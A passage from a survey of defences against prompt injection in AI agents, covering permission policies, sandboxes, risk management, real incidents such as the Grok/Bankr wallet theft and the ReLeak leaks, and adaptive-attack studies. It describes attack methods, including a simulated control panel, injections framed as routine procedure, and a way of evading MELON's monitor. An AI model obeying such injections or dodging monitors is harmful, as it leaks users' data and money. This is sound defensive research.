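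Some systems ask the user about unlisted actions instead of blocking them. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks each call against lists of forbidden and permitted commands, file paths and network destinations. It blocks any call that matches a forbidden pattern, even if the call also matches a permitted one, and asks the user about calls that match neither. This allows agents to complete more unusual tasks than blocking every unlisted action would, but users have to answer more questions.

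### Policies that people write in advance

A policy like the one above suits an assistant with one regular job, but works less well for a general assistant because the same action can be right for one request and wrong for another. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) addresses this by having developers write, or use language models to write, separate rules for each purpose they expect a user to have. The rules stay fixed and can be inspected, but someone has to predict users' purposes.

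Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, measured the effects of a single fixed policy. They gave an agent 20 tasks involving files and emails, such as backing up important documents, and ran it under four arrangements. They also planted an email containing a request to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. The table shows the average over five runs.

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
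|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allowing everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbidding all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Written by a model for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

Under the strict policy, the agent completed no tasks because every task required it to write something. The policies written for each task blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test was small and used tasks the researchers had invented, and one planted message is little evidence of how well the policies would work against a determined attacker.

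### Policies that a model writes from the request

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, produces those policies with a language model that reads the user's request before the agent starts work. The model also sees information the developer trusts, such as the names of the user's folders, but never the contents of an email or a web page, so an attacker's text cannot influence the policy. Ordinary code enforces the policy, and each rule comes with a written reason so that a person can review it.

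In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The model's policy forbids deletion and allows sending only from Alice, only to addresses at work.com, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. Even this short policy contains a mistake. Its recipient pattern matches "@work.com" anywhere in the address, not just at the end, so it would also accept an address at work.com.example.net, which a stranger could control.

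Like CaMeL's program, a policy written in advance cannot cover steps that depend on what the agent reads. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email.

Progent lets the policy change during the work. After some tool calls, a model proposes a new policy based on what the agent has just read. That text may be hostile, so a separate program compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

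A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If such a call exists, the change expands the agent's permissions and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, since the permissions can only shrink unless somebody agrees to extend them.

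In the main example, the policy both expands and narrows. A user asks the agent to follow the instructions in Alice's email, and the first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the policy must expand to let the agent read the messages and post to Slack. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow posts to that name only. One of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this misleads the model that writes the policy, sending email would require another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

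On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The researchers approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so monotonic confinement contributed nothing to the 1.0%, which measures how well the model wrote policies when facing the benchmark's attacks. The first policy alone lowered the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

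*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results may cause Progent's updates to relax its restrictions. The solver prevents this from happening unnoticed, but it cannot tell a needed expansion of permissions from a malicious one, and in the example both begin with an email. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few decisions to make, though an attacker would want to influence those same decisions.

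### Policies based on where a value came from

Conditions on the form of an argument have a basic weakness. A thief's account number looks like any other account number, so a rule that describes valid numbers will accept it. A list such as `PAYEES` avoids this, but only for values that somebody has recorded beforehand. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, check the origin of each value instead. They trust three origins:

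- the user's request and the user's own identity on the platform
- content from a source that the request names and the platform has authenticated, such as an email whose sender's address the mail system has verified
- the user's own protected records, such as a log of past payments

Before deployment, developers list every tool that can change something and mark its sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. Each of these arguments gets a default rule about acceptable origins. When a request arrives, a language model called the router reads only trusted text and adjusts the rules to the task. During the work, ordinary code records the origin of everything the agent reads. Before each consequential call, the code checks whether each sensitive value appears in an acceptable text. For a rule *m* at step *t*, the acceptable values are

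Admₜ(*m*) = { *v* : *v* occurs whole in some text in Cₜ(*a*), for some origin *a* in A(*m*) }

Here A(*m*) is the set of origins the rule accepts, and Cₜ(*a*) is the set of texts from origin *a* that are available by step *t*. The word "whole" is needed because a trusted mention of notevil.com should not permit evil.com.

If the platform records origins accurately and the developers have listed every sensitive argument, a rule of this kind will block any sensitive value that appears only in text an attacker could write, however the attack is worded. The attack can still change which calls the agent attempts and steer the agent toward the wrong value among the acceptable ones.

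The researchers tested the router's contribution on AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark of open-ended tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks when there was no attack, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. With only the default rules, it completed 25.0% of tasks and no attack succeeded. A policy that accepted any value from anywhere in the environment completed about as many tasks as ROPE, but 30.6% of attacks succeeded. Adjusting the rules to the request therefore let ROPE complete more tasks but made it slightly less robust to attacks.

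For the supplier emails, the rule could accept account numbers only from the firm's records, which gives the same result as `PAYEES`. If the owner told the assistant to use the account in the paper supplier's email, the rule could accept that supplier's authenticated messages. A thief writing from another address would fail the check, but one who had broken into the supplier's mailbox would pass it.

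ROPE also blocks some legitimate payments. In one test, the user asked the agent to download an electricity bill from the supplier's website and pay it according to the instructions in the bill, which was the only place the payee's account number appeared. ROPE doesn't trust a downloaded file unless the platform can verify who wrote it, so it blocked the payment. Of 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had blocked a call, 83 failed because the needed value appeared only in untrusted text.

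### When an allowed tool receives the attacker's argument

The electricity bill is a hard case because, as with the supplier invoices, the tool that pays the bill can also pay a thief. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses the term "within-tool hijacking" for an attack that keeps the expected tool but changes its arguments.

ToolFence turns the user's request into narrow permissions. Before the work begins, a language model writes these permissions, given only the request and trusted tool descriptions. Each permission covers one tool and limits how many times the agent may use it. It also requires each sensitive argument to match an exact value, taken from the request or a trusted record, or to come from a particular field in a particular tool's output. Arguments that cannot do harm are unrestricted.

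In the researchers' example, the user authorises one payment of $100 to BillPay. Some text the agent reads proposes $100 to Mallory instead. Before a call runs, ordinary code checks three things:

1. A permission exists for this tool at this stage of the task.
2. Every sensitive argument matches the value or source in the permission.
3. The permission has a use left.

The payment to Mallory fails the second check, and a repeat of the payment to BillPay fails the third. The researchers represent these conditions as a Petri net, a diagram in which an event can occur only when the right tokens are in place. Text from tools goes into a part of the net that holds evidence, and evidence can never create a permission token.

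On ASB, a benchmark that includes planted instructions and poisoned memories, attacks on an agent using Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 5.1% of the time with the full system and 24.0% of the time without its argument checks.

ToolFence and ROPE handle the unpaid bill differently. If the user names a bill file as the source of the payee, ToolFence can tie the recipient to that file and make the payment. It would block an instruction in another message to pay a different account. But if an attacker had altered the bill itself, ToolFence would accept the attacker's account number because it came from the file the user named. ROPE would refuse to pay the bill whether or not it had been altered. Neither can determine whether the number in the bill is genuine, so the developer has to decide whether paying an attacker or refusing a genuine bill would harm the user more.

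ToolFence also returns some decisions to a language model. When the agent needs a permission that the original plan left out, a separate model judges whether the request justifies it. Removing this step lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, but attackers can also exploit it. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks spread over many steps, 29.4% of attacks succeeded with Qwen3-max as the agent and 38.3% with Llama 3.3 70B. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can plant instructions in several records until a harmful action looks like a necessary part of the task, and the judging model may then approve too much. ROPE stopped every AgentLAB attack in its own tests, but the results aren't directly comparable because those tests used different settings and models.

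### Sandboxes

Checks on tool names and arguments reveal much less when the tool can run any program. A coding agent may have a single tool that runs commands, and one command can start a script that does hundreds of things. ClawGuard looks for disguised commands, such as encoded text, and refers them to the user, but a harmless-looking command can still start a harmful program.

A sandbox applies the limits to the program while it runs. The operating system might let the program read one project folder, write to a temporary folder and connect to two named servers. Any attempt to open another file or reach another address fails, whether it comes from the agent, a script or a downloaded program. For the owner's assistant, a sandbox could allow connections only to the mail server and the bank.

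A sandbox limits what an attack can do but does not detect it. A manipulated agent inside one can still damage any file it is allowed to change and send data out through any server it is allowed to contact. A sandbox that allows a connection to the bank does not distinguish an honest payment from a theft, so the firm would still need the payment rules. But the sandbox's limits hold even for attacks nobody has thought of, and the developer can estimate the worst outcome from the list of permitted files and servers.

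### When the policy is wrong

Critics of machine-checked permissions mostly accept that code can enforce a policy, but they doubt that anyone can write the right one. Bhattarai and Vu treat this as the most serious objection. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe, and they expect a cautious policy to block some legitimate work. They reply that a trained model faces the same problem and relies on pattern recognition, whereas a gate only has to enforce what people have decided. This is a good answer for a firm that knows its suppliers and its spending limits. It helps less with a request such as "sort out whatever is in my inbox", because the user has not decided anything that a policy could enforce.

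A model that writes the policy may also misunderstand the request or grant too much. One remedy is a fixed policy that overrides the model's. In Progent, an organisation can permanently forbid certain calls, and no policy written for a single task can permit them. The owner could set the payee list in the fixed policy and let a model write only the narrower rules for each day's work.

In ROPE's tests, this remedy improved security but reduced task completion. Over 60 tasks, a router using Claude Opus 4.8 loosened 2 default rules, while one using the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67, and the attack success rate rose to 5.8%. No attack succeeded with any router when the software discarded every change that loosened a default. But with the cheaper routers, the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of tasks, about half as many as with Opus 4.8 and no such restriction.

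Conseca's policies, like CaMeL's, check each action separately, so they would not stop an agent from flooding an inbox one harmless email at a time, as Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) argues that a system should check four things at every step: who gave the command, whether the overall task is legitimate, whether the action serves the task, and whether the data is allowed to go where the action sends it. ToolFence's limits on stages and repeated use cover part of this. Deciding whether an action serves the task often takes judgement, which simple rules cannot supply.

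Other harm does not involve a sensitive argument. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 standard attacks that succeeded against ROPE in their tests. In 23, the agent made no harmful tool call but recommended the attacker's hotel to the user. In 21, it sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a destination the rules properly allowed. In the remaining 7, the user had let a sensitive choice depend entirely on text that an attacker could write. A policy could prevent the second kind by forbidding the agent to write its own messages, but then the owner's assistant could not answer the suppliers.

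## The view that the remaining risk can be managed without being removed

Ordinary code can block a payment to an unlisted account, but it cannot catch every forged invoice or false recommendation. People who hold the fifth view expect any defence to leave gaps like these, and they compare the remaining risk to fraud. Fraudsters deceive people every day, yet banks still issue cards and firms still let employees pay bills, because spending limits, monitoring and quick action keep the losses bearable. They think an agent with imperfect defences can also be worth using if similar controls limit the losses.

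OpenAI took this position in December 2025, when it wrote that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, agrees that a company cannot solve this problem and then move on.

### The comparison with fraud

OpenAI developed the comparison in March 2026 with the example of a customer service worker who can give refunds and gift cards. The employer sets rules but expects some customers to lie, perhaps by claiming that a refund never arrived. Separate software therefore caps the refunds and flags suspected phishing emails, so a deceived worker can do only limited damage. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a person in the agent's position would work under, and to build those.

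One reason for this advice is that filters usually miss attacks that read like ordinary messages. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers, that looked like a routine follow-up to a work meeting and succeeded in 50% of tests.

OpenAI therefore also checks where information is going. A system called Safe Url detects when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and looks for another way to do the task. The check can work even when the attack has fooled the model.

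The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with fraud misleading. Fraud exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, and training can make people more careful. Prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models, and OpenAI has to fix that flaw. The article argues that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

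The Decoder is right that the causes differ, but a cap on refunds limits the loss whatever the cause. The point about responsibility is harder to answer. Card fraud is tolerable for customers partly because banks often refund them. If an agent pays a thief and the user bears the loss, the user is worse off than a cardholder who gets a refund, even if the two kinds of fraud are equally common.

### Official and industry guidance

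The UK's National Cyber Security Centre accepts that some risk will remain but is more cautious about which agents people should build. In his post for the centre, David C advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and to assume that an attacker could do anything the agent's tools allow. He recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more control over the firm's bank account than the stranger has.

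He also recommends logging the agent's actions. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failed tool calls may expose them early. He warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He writes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, describes the layers in more detail. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides the controls among four parts of an agent:

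- Developers can train the model to give trusted instructions priority.
- Around the model, they can add guardrail classifiers, along with fixed limits such as sandboxes and restrictions on network access.
- The harness can log and check actions, because every action passes through it.
- For external tools, developers can keep a directory of vetted products and test anything else in a sandbox before it touches real data.

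The Forum says developers should not rely on detection alone, since the same injection might do little in a sandboxed agent with narrow permissions but leak data from one with access to stored passwords. It also says fixed limits alone may make an agent less useful than developers want, so they may add classifiers, which are less certain but less restrictive. For higher-risk uses, it suggests denying the agent one of the three properties in Willison's trifecta.

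The Forum's members sell agents and so have a commercial reason to consider the remaining risk acceptable. The National Cyber Security Centre sells none and recommends many of the same measures, which makes the list more credible. The Forum advises companies to weigh security against usability, but it does not say how much risk is acceptable.

The other part of the case is a fast response to new attacks. OpenAI retrains its Atlas agent on new attacks and uses the records of those attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. It can do the same with techniques it sees real attackers use. According to OpenAI, an updated agent detected the planted email that had made an earlier version send a resignation letter, and asked the user what to do.

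### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an agent has three defences, each of which misses 10% of attacks. The share of attacks that gets past all three is

P(all miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses what the first missed) × P(third misses what both missed)

The result depends on how much the defences' failures overlap. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Overlap between failures | Missed by the first | Of those, missed by the second | Of those, missed by the third | Attacks that get through |
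|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1%, or 10 in 10,000 |
| Partial | 10% | 50% | 80% | 4%, or 400 in 10,000 |
| Complete | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10%, or 1,000 in 10,000 |

In the last row, the second and third defences add no protection. This can happen when the agent, the classifier that reads its input and the monitor that checks its actions are all language models trained on similar examples. A malicious email that looks like normal business may fool all three.

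A payment limit written in ordinary code fails for different reasons than a classifier does. It will block a £50,000 payment however convincing the email requesting it is, but it will allow a forged invoice for £500. A system that already has three classifiers may therefore gain more protection from a payment limit than from a fourth classifier.

The percentages in the table also depend on the mix of attacks staying fixed, whereas a real attacker looks for the kind that all the defences miss. Anyone who can use the same product can test messages on their own account and keep one that works. If that message works reliably, the attacker's success rate is close to 100%, even though the defences stop 90% or 99.9% of the attacks in the developer's test set.

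The reward for finding an attack that works grows with the number of users, because copies of an agent share their weaknesses. If an attack works 30% of the time on an assistant with 10 million users, an attacker who reaches 1% of them succeeds about 30,000 times. The total harm depends largely on how many messages the attacker can send before the vendor notices and updates the agent.

### How much the firm's owner could lose

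The owner of the firm with the email assistant could treat forged invoices as a business cost. Suppose 200 arrive in a year and the bank refuses any payment above £2,000 by the assistant. If 0.1% get through, the expected loss is 200 × 0.001 × £2,000 = £400, which may be far less than a bookkeeper's time would cost. If 10% get through, the expected loss is £40,000. If every thief learns to write invoices that work, it could reach £400,000.

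The owner cannot tell in advance which of these figures applies, because nobody can measure how the defences will perform against attacks that do not yet exist. But the owner controls the limits, and a further limit of £5,000 a month on the assistant's total payments would cap the firm's losses from forgeries at £60,000 a year, however many succeeded. The owner could lower this limit until the firm could afford the worst case, but the assistant would then pay fewer real invoices unattended.

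This calculation works for money because a bank can cap a payment and sometimes recover it. The harm from leaking customers' medical records has no equivalent cap, and nobody can take the information back. The comparison with fraud therefore justifies more autonomy for an agent that makes small payments than for one that handles confidential information.

### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

Much of the public evidence comes from researchers who attacked products and then told the vendor. One of the best-known flaws is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), found in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. The attack leaked private text through the web address of an image that Copilot tried to load (TechRadar, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*).

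Microsoft responded by restricting where a browser could load such images from. In 2026, researchers at Cato AI Labs demonstrated three ways around the restriction, collectively called ReLeak, using routes it did not cover, such as a Microsoft service that inspects saved documents. Copilot rejected their direct instruction but complied when the email presented it as a routine business requirement, and it did not ask the user before sending the data.

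They found no evidence that criminals had used ReLeak, and Microsoft fixed all three flaws between mid-September and mid-November. However, Microsoft's earlier fix had blocked only one of the ways data could leak out, which shows the weakness of relying on fast response.

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at Bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a customer €0.02 with an injection in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and delivered a personalised phishing message inside the bank's app. An attacker could repeat this cheaply, since the payments needed to reach a million customers would total €20,000.

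This was also a demonstration, reported by Blue41, a company that sells security for agents. The attack ends in ordinary fraud against a person, but the victim sees the message in an app they have good reason to trust, so the precautions people learn against suspicious emails may not help.

Monitoring can also detect an attack too late. Researchers at Salt Labs emailed disguised code to Manus, an agent connected to a Gmail account. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus ran the code while trying to decode it and warned the user only afterwards. The attack no longer works. A late warning may still help someone cancel a payment, but it cannot undo data theft.

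In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July. Their targets included Claude for Chrome and an agent's memory. Demonstrations like these show that a product had a flaw, but not how often criminals find and use such flaws.

### A real theft from an AI-linked wallet

On 4 May 2026 an attacker used two agents, Grok and Bankr, to steal cryptocurrency. Grok is xAI's chatbot, which answers people on the social network X. Bankr carries out cryptocurrency transactions there. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for any X account that interacts with it, so Grok's account had one.

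BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes how an attacker first sent Grok's wallet a membership token that switched on Bankr's full transfer powers. The attacker then sent Grok a message that made it tell Bankr to transfer three billion DRB tokens, worth about $174,000. Bankr made the transfer, which its team later attributed to prompt injection. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, adds that the message was in Morse code. The AI Incident Database also lists the case. AMBCrypto cites reports that 80% to 88% of the money was returned after public pressure, but official statements had not fully confirmed this.

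The attacker gave the instruction to Grok, which passed it to Bankr, and Bankr treated it as coming from the wallet's owner. Peters-Gill and colleagues produced a similar failure in the laboratory when one agent passed a planted instruction to another. The wallet also lacked the kind of limit OpenAI recommends. A stranger could expand its permissions by sending it a gift, and no cap stopped the transfer. A low cap that outsiders could not change would have made the theft much smaller, even if both agents were just as easy to deceive.

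A real attacker also made the altered version of the coding agent Cline, though it did little harm. Others appear to hope to profit from such attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way.

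All of these cases involve an attacker. An agent can also do harm by trying to fulfil an honest request in a way the user did not intend, and the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes such accidents from attacks. Sandboxes and payment limits reduce the damage from both, but a company cannot use a count of accidents to work out how often attackers succeed.

### How common injections are on the web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers searched for typical phrases, used the company's Gemini model to judge whether each passage was out of place, and checked the results by hand. Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away from a site. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, and most of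 these were crude.

Google's malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute figures, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The company expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and criminals can use their own agents to reduce the cost of attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the security company Forcepoint published further examples in the same week.

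Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give the counts that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases, then reviewed the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. The sites' own operators wrote about 80% of the injections.

With two further sources, the researchers collected 15,387 injections. About 70% were in parts of a page that a browser does not display. The largest group, 8,894, tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense, while 4,093 tried to protect personal information or copyrighted work and 3,096 tried to expose automated visitors. Only 13 tried to steal data. Most of this activity therefore looks like a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their content.

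The results also confirm that people reuse injections. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the collection, and the most common one appeared 3,504 times. Khodayari and colleagues tested the injections in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models followed the injections up to 8% of the time when they received only a page's plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

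### Why past losses are a poor guide

These studies suggest that an agent reading random web pages in early 2026 would rarely have encountered a competent attempt at theft. They are much weaker evidence about an agent that reads a company's email, because neither covered private mailboxes. Google's archive also leaves out most social media. Both studies began by searching for known phrases, which would miss a message written like normal business correspondence, the type OpenAI considers most effective. Victims may also never learn that an agent leaked their data, and companies that do learn of a leak may not disclose it.

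Attackers' incentives are changing too. TechRadar cites a 2026 survey by the security company Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts. If more people grant this access, a successful attack will be worth more, even if each new model is harder to deceive.

The history of SQL injection suggests that the worst damage from a flaw may come well after its discovery. David C notes that people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when databases had become central to many websites and few sites had protected themselves. He fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

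## Do models hold out against attackers who adapt?

Most injections that researchers have found on public web pages are copies of a few templates. A thief who wanted one firm's money would probably take more trouble. He could email the firm's AI assistant, watch what happened, and rewrite the email until it worked. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack, which is one designed or revised to beat the particular defence it faces. Adaptive attacks matter most to people who expect training to make agents safe, because their case depends on how the model itself behaves when attacked.

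### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates safety

The usual way to test a defence is to run a published list of attacks against it and count how many succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gives a false sense of security. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The attacks on a public list once worked against some earlier model. People who design a new defence have usually seen them and often train it on similar ones, so a low attack success rate may only show that the defence blocks familiar attacks. This kind of overfitting does limited harm elsewhere in machine learning, where most new inputs resemble the old ones, but attackers look for unfamiliar inputs.

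Some designers also test with automated tools such as GCG. Nasr and colleagues object that designers mostly run these tools unchanged and with little computing power. GCG is also slow, needing 256,000 queries at its standard settings (500 rounds of 512) to produce a 20-token string. Skilled human attackers routinely do better by trial and error.

Computer vision went through the same cycle earlier. Researchers published many defences against images altered to fool a classifier, and others regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. Cryptographers avoid this by assuming from the start that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues make the same assumption about attacks on language models, and would not call a defence strong if someone could break it in a day with a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

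### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

The researchers took 12 published defences and chose an attack to suit each one. All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the scores to write better candidates. The team ran this loop in four ways:

- A gradient attack uses the model's internal calculations to decide which tokens to change. It needs full access to the model, and the researchers found it the least reliable.
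- In a reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes the candidates, and training adjusts that model to produce more of the kind that score well.
- A search attack keeps the best candidates so far and has a language model rewrite them, much as a breeder selects animals.
- More than 500 people attacked the defences by hand in an online contest.

Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The team tested the other ten against prompt injection.

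| Defence | How it is supposed to work | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special delimiters show the model which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The user's request appears again after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | An optimised prompt tells the model to avoid harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | The model trains on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
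| StruQ | The model trains to ignore instructions inside data | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | The model trains to prefer replies that ignore injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate classifier flags attacks | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier flags attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A model must still be able to repeat a secret key after reading the text | Every case tested |
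| MELON | A second run with a different request exposes tool calls that the user did not cause | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo's standard attacks, the rate was as low as 1% for the two defences that only change the prompt and 2% for Meta-SecAlign. Adaptive attacks raised all three rates to nearly 100%.

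Successful attacks often read like office procedure. One beat Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, by presenting the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before fulfilling that request. The repetition didn't help because the model took the harmful step in order to do what the user wanted. Classifiers missed similar texts because a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate messages. The model attacking StruQ learned to imitate system instructions.

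The search attack got past the MELON defence more often when the attacking model was told how the defence worked. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs make the same tool call, the call must have come from the tool results, and MELON raises an alarm. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model had no description of MELON. When the researchers gave it one, it soon wrote injections that told the agent to behave innocently whenever it was summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

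On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the automated search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the team tested each one on roughly the benchmarks its designers had used. The attackers also had favourable conditions. For example, the search program used against the classifiers had access to their confidence scores, which outsiders usually can't see. The team tested no design like CaMeL, in which ordinary code limits what a fooled model can do. The results are therefore evidence against prompting, filtering and training on prepared attacks, but not for or against containment and permission policies.

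Nasr and colleagues also leave open the possibility that training can help. They report that one method produced meaningful robustness in computer vision by searching for the best attack against the current model at every stage of training. Even then, the model resisted only the kinds of attack that the search covered. OpenAI and Anthropic now train their models in a broadly similar way, so their recent models are a fairer test of this approach than StruQ or Meta-SecAlign.

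### A public competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a large public test of this kind, a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the British and American government institutes for AI security and several AI companies. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios.

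Each scenario began partway through an agent's work. In one, a user had asked an assistant to look for urgent emails, and the participant wrote the body of a marketing email in the inbox. The attack had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no hint of what had happened. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved ordinary tools such as email, 15 coding, and 8 operating a computer through screenshots.

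The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts, and no model resisted every attack. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). They succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents with ordinary tools, such as email assistants, compared with 3.1% on computer-use agents and 2.5% on coding agents.

Even against Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found one in all 37. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

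The researchers then tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten a weak model rarely beat a strong one. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. But the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. An attacker who does not know which model a company uses would therefore benefit from developing attacks against the most robust one.

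One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. The attackers told the model it was inside a simulation with its own control panel, which led it to treat the injected text as privileged instructions. Dziemian and colleagues see this as evidence of a weakness in how developers in general train models to follow instructions, and call for defences outside the model as well.

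Participants in the competition could read the whole conversation up to the injection and knew which tool call they had to cause. A stranger writing to a firm would know much less. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the attack success rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn.

That is right about the attackers' knowledge but not about their skill. The averages include beginners' clumsy attempts, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Attacks that had already beaten a Claude or GPT model worked at least half the time when the researchers repeated them on the same model. The average of 0.5% is therefore far below the success rate of an attacker who has already found one of these attacks.

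The test also covered only one turn, so attackers could not keep trying over several messages. Evidence from jailbreaking suggests that extra turns help attackers. VentureBeat cites Promptfoo's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in which the attack success rate rose from 4.3% at the start to 78.5% over several turns.

Finally, the organisers switched off extended reasoning, or "thinking", for 10 of the 13 models. It is unclear whether this made the models easier or harder to attack. Thinking lowered the success rate of the collected attacks on Kimi K2 from 35% to 30%. But on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 was easier to attack when thinking was enabled, and Anthropic could not explain why.

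### How risk grows with repeated attempts

If attempts are independent, an attack with a 1% chance of success has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Opus 4.6, reports a test of repeated attacks on the model while it operated a computer without extra safeguards. The model failed 17.8% of the time when the attacker had one attempt, and in 78.6% of scenarios when the attacker had 200. With independent attempts, a 17.8% chance of success would make at least one success in 200 nearly certain.

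The table compares the formula with measured results for several models. The Claude models ran without extra safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol ran on OpenAI's public service, which may have included some. The later figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| Test | Success per attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
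| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

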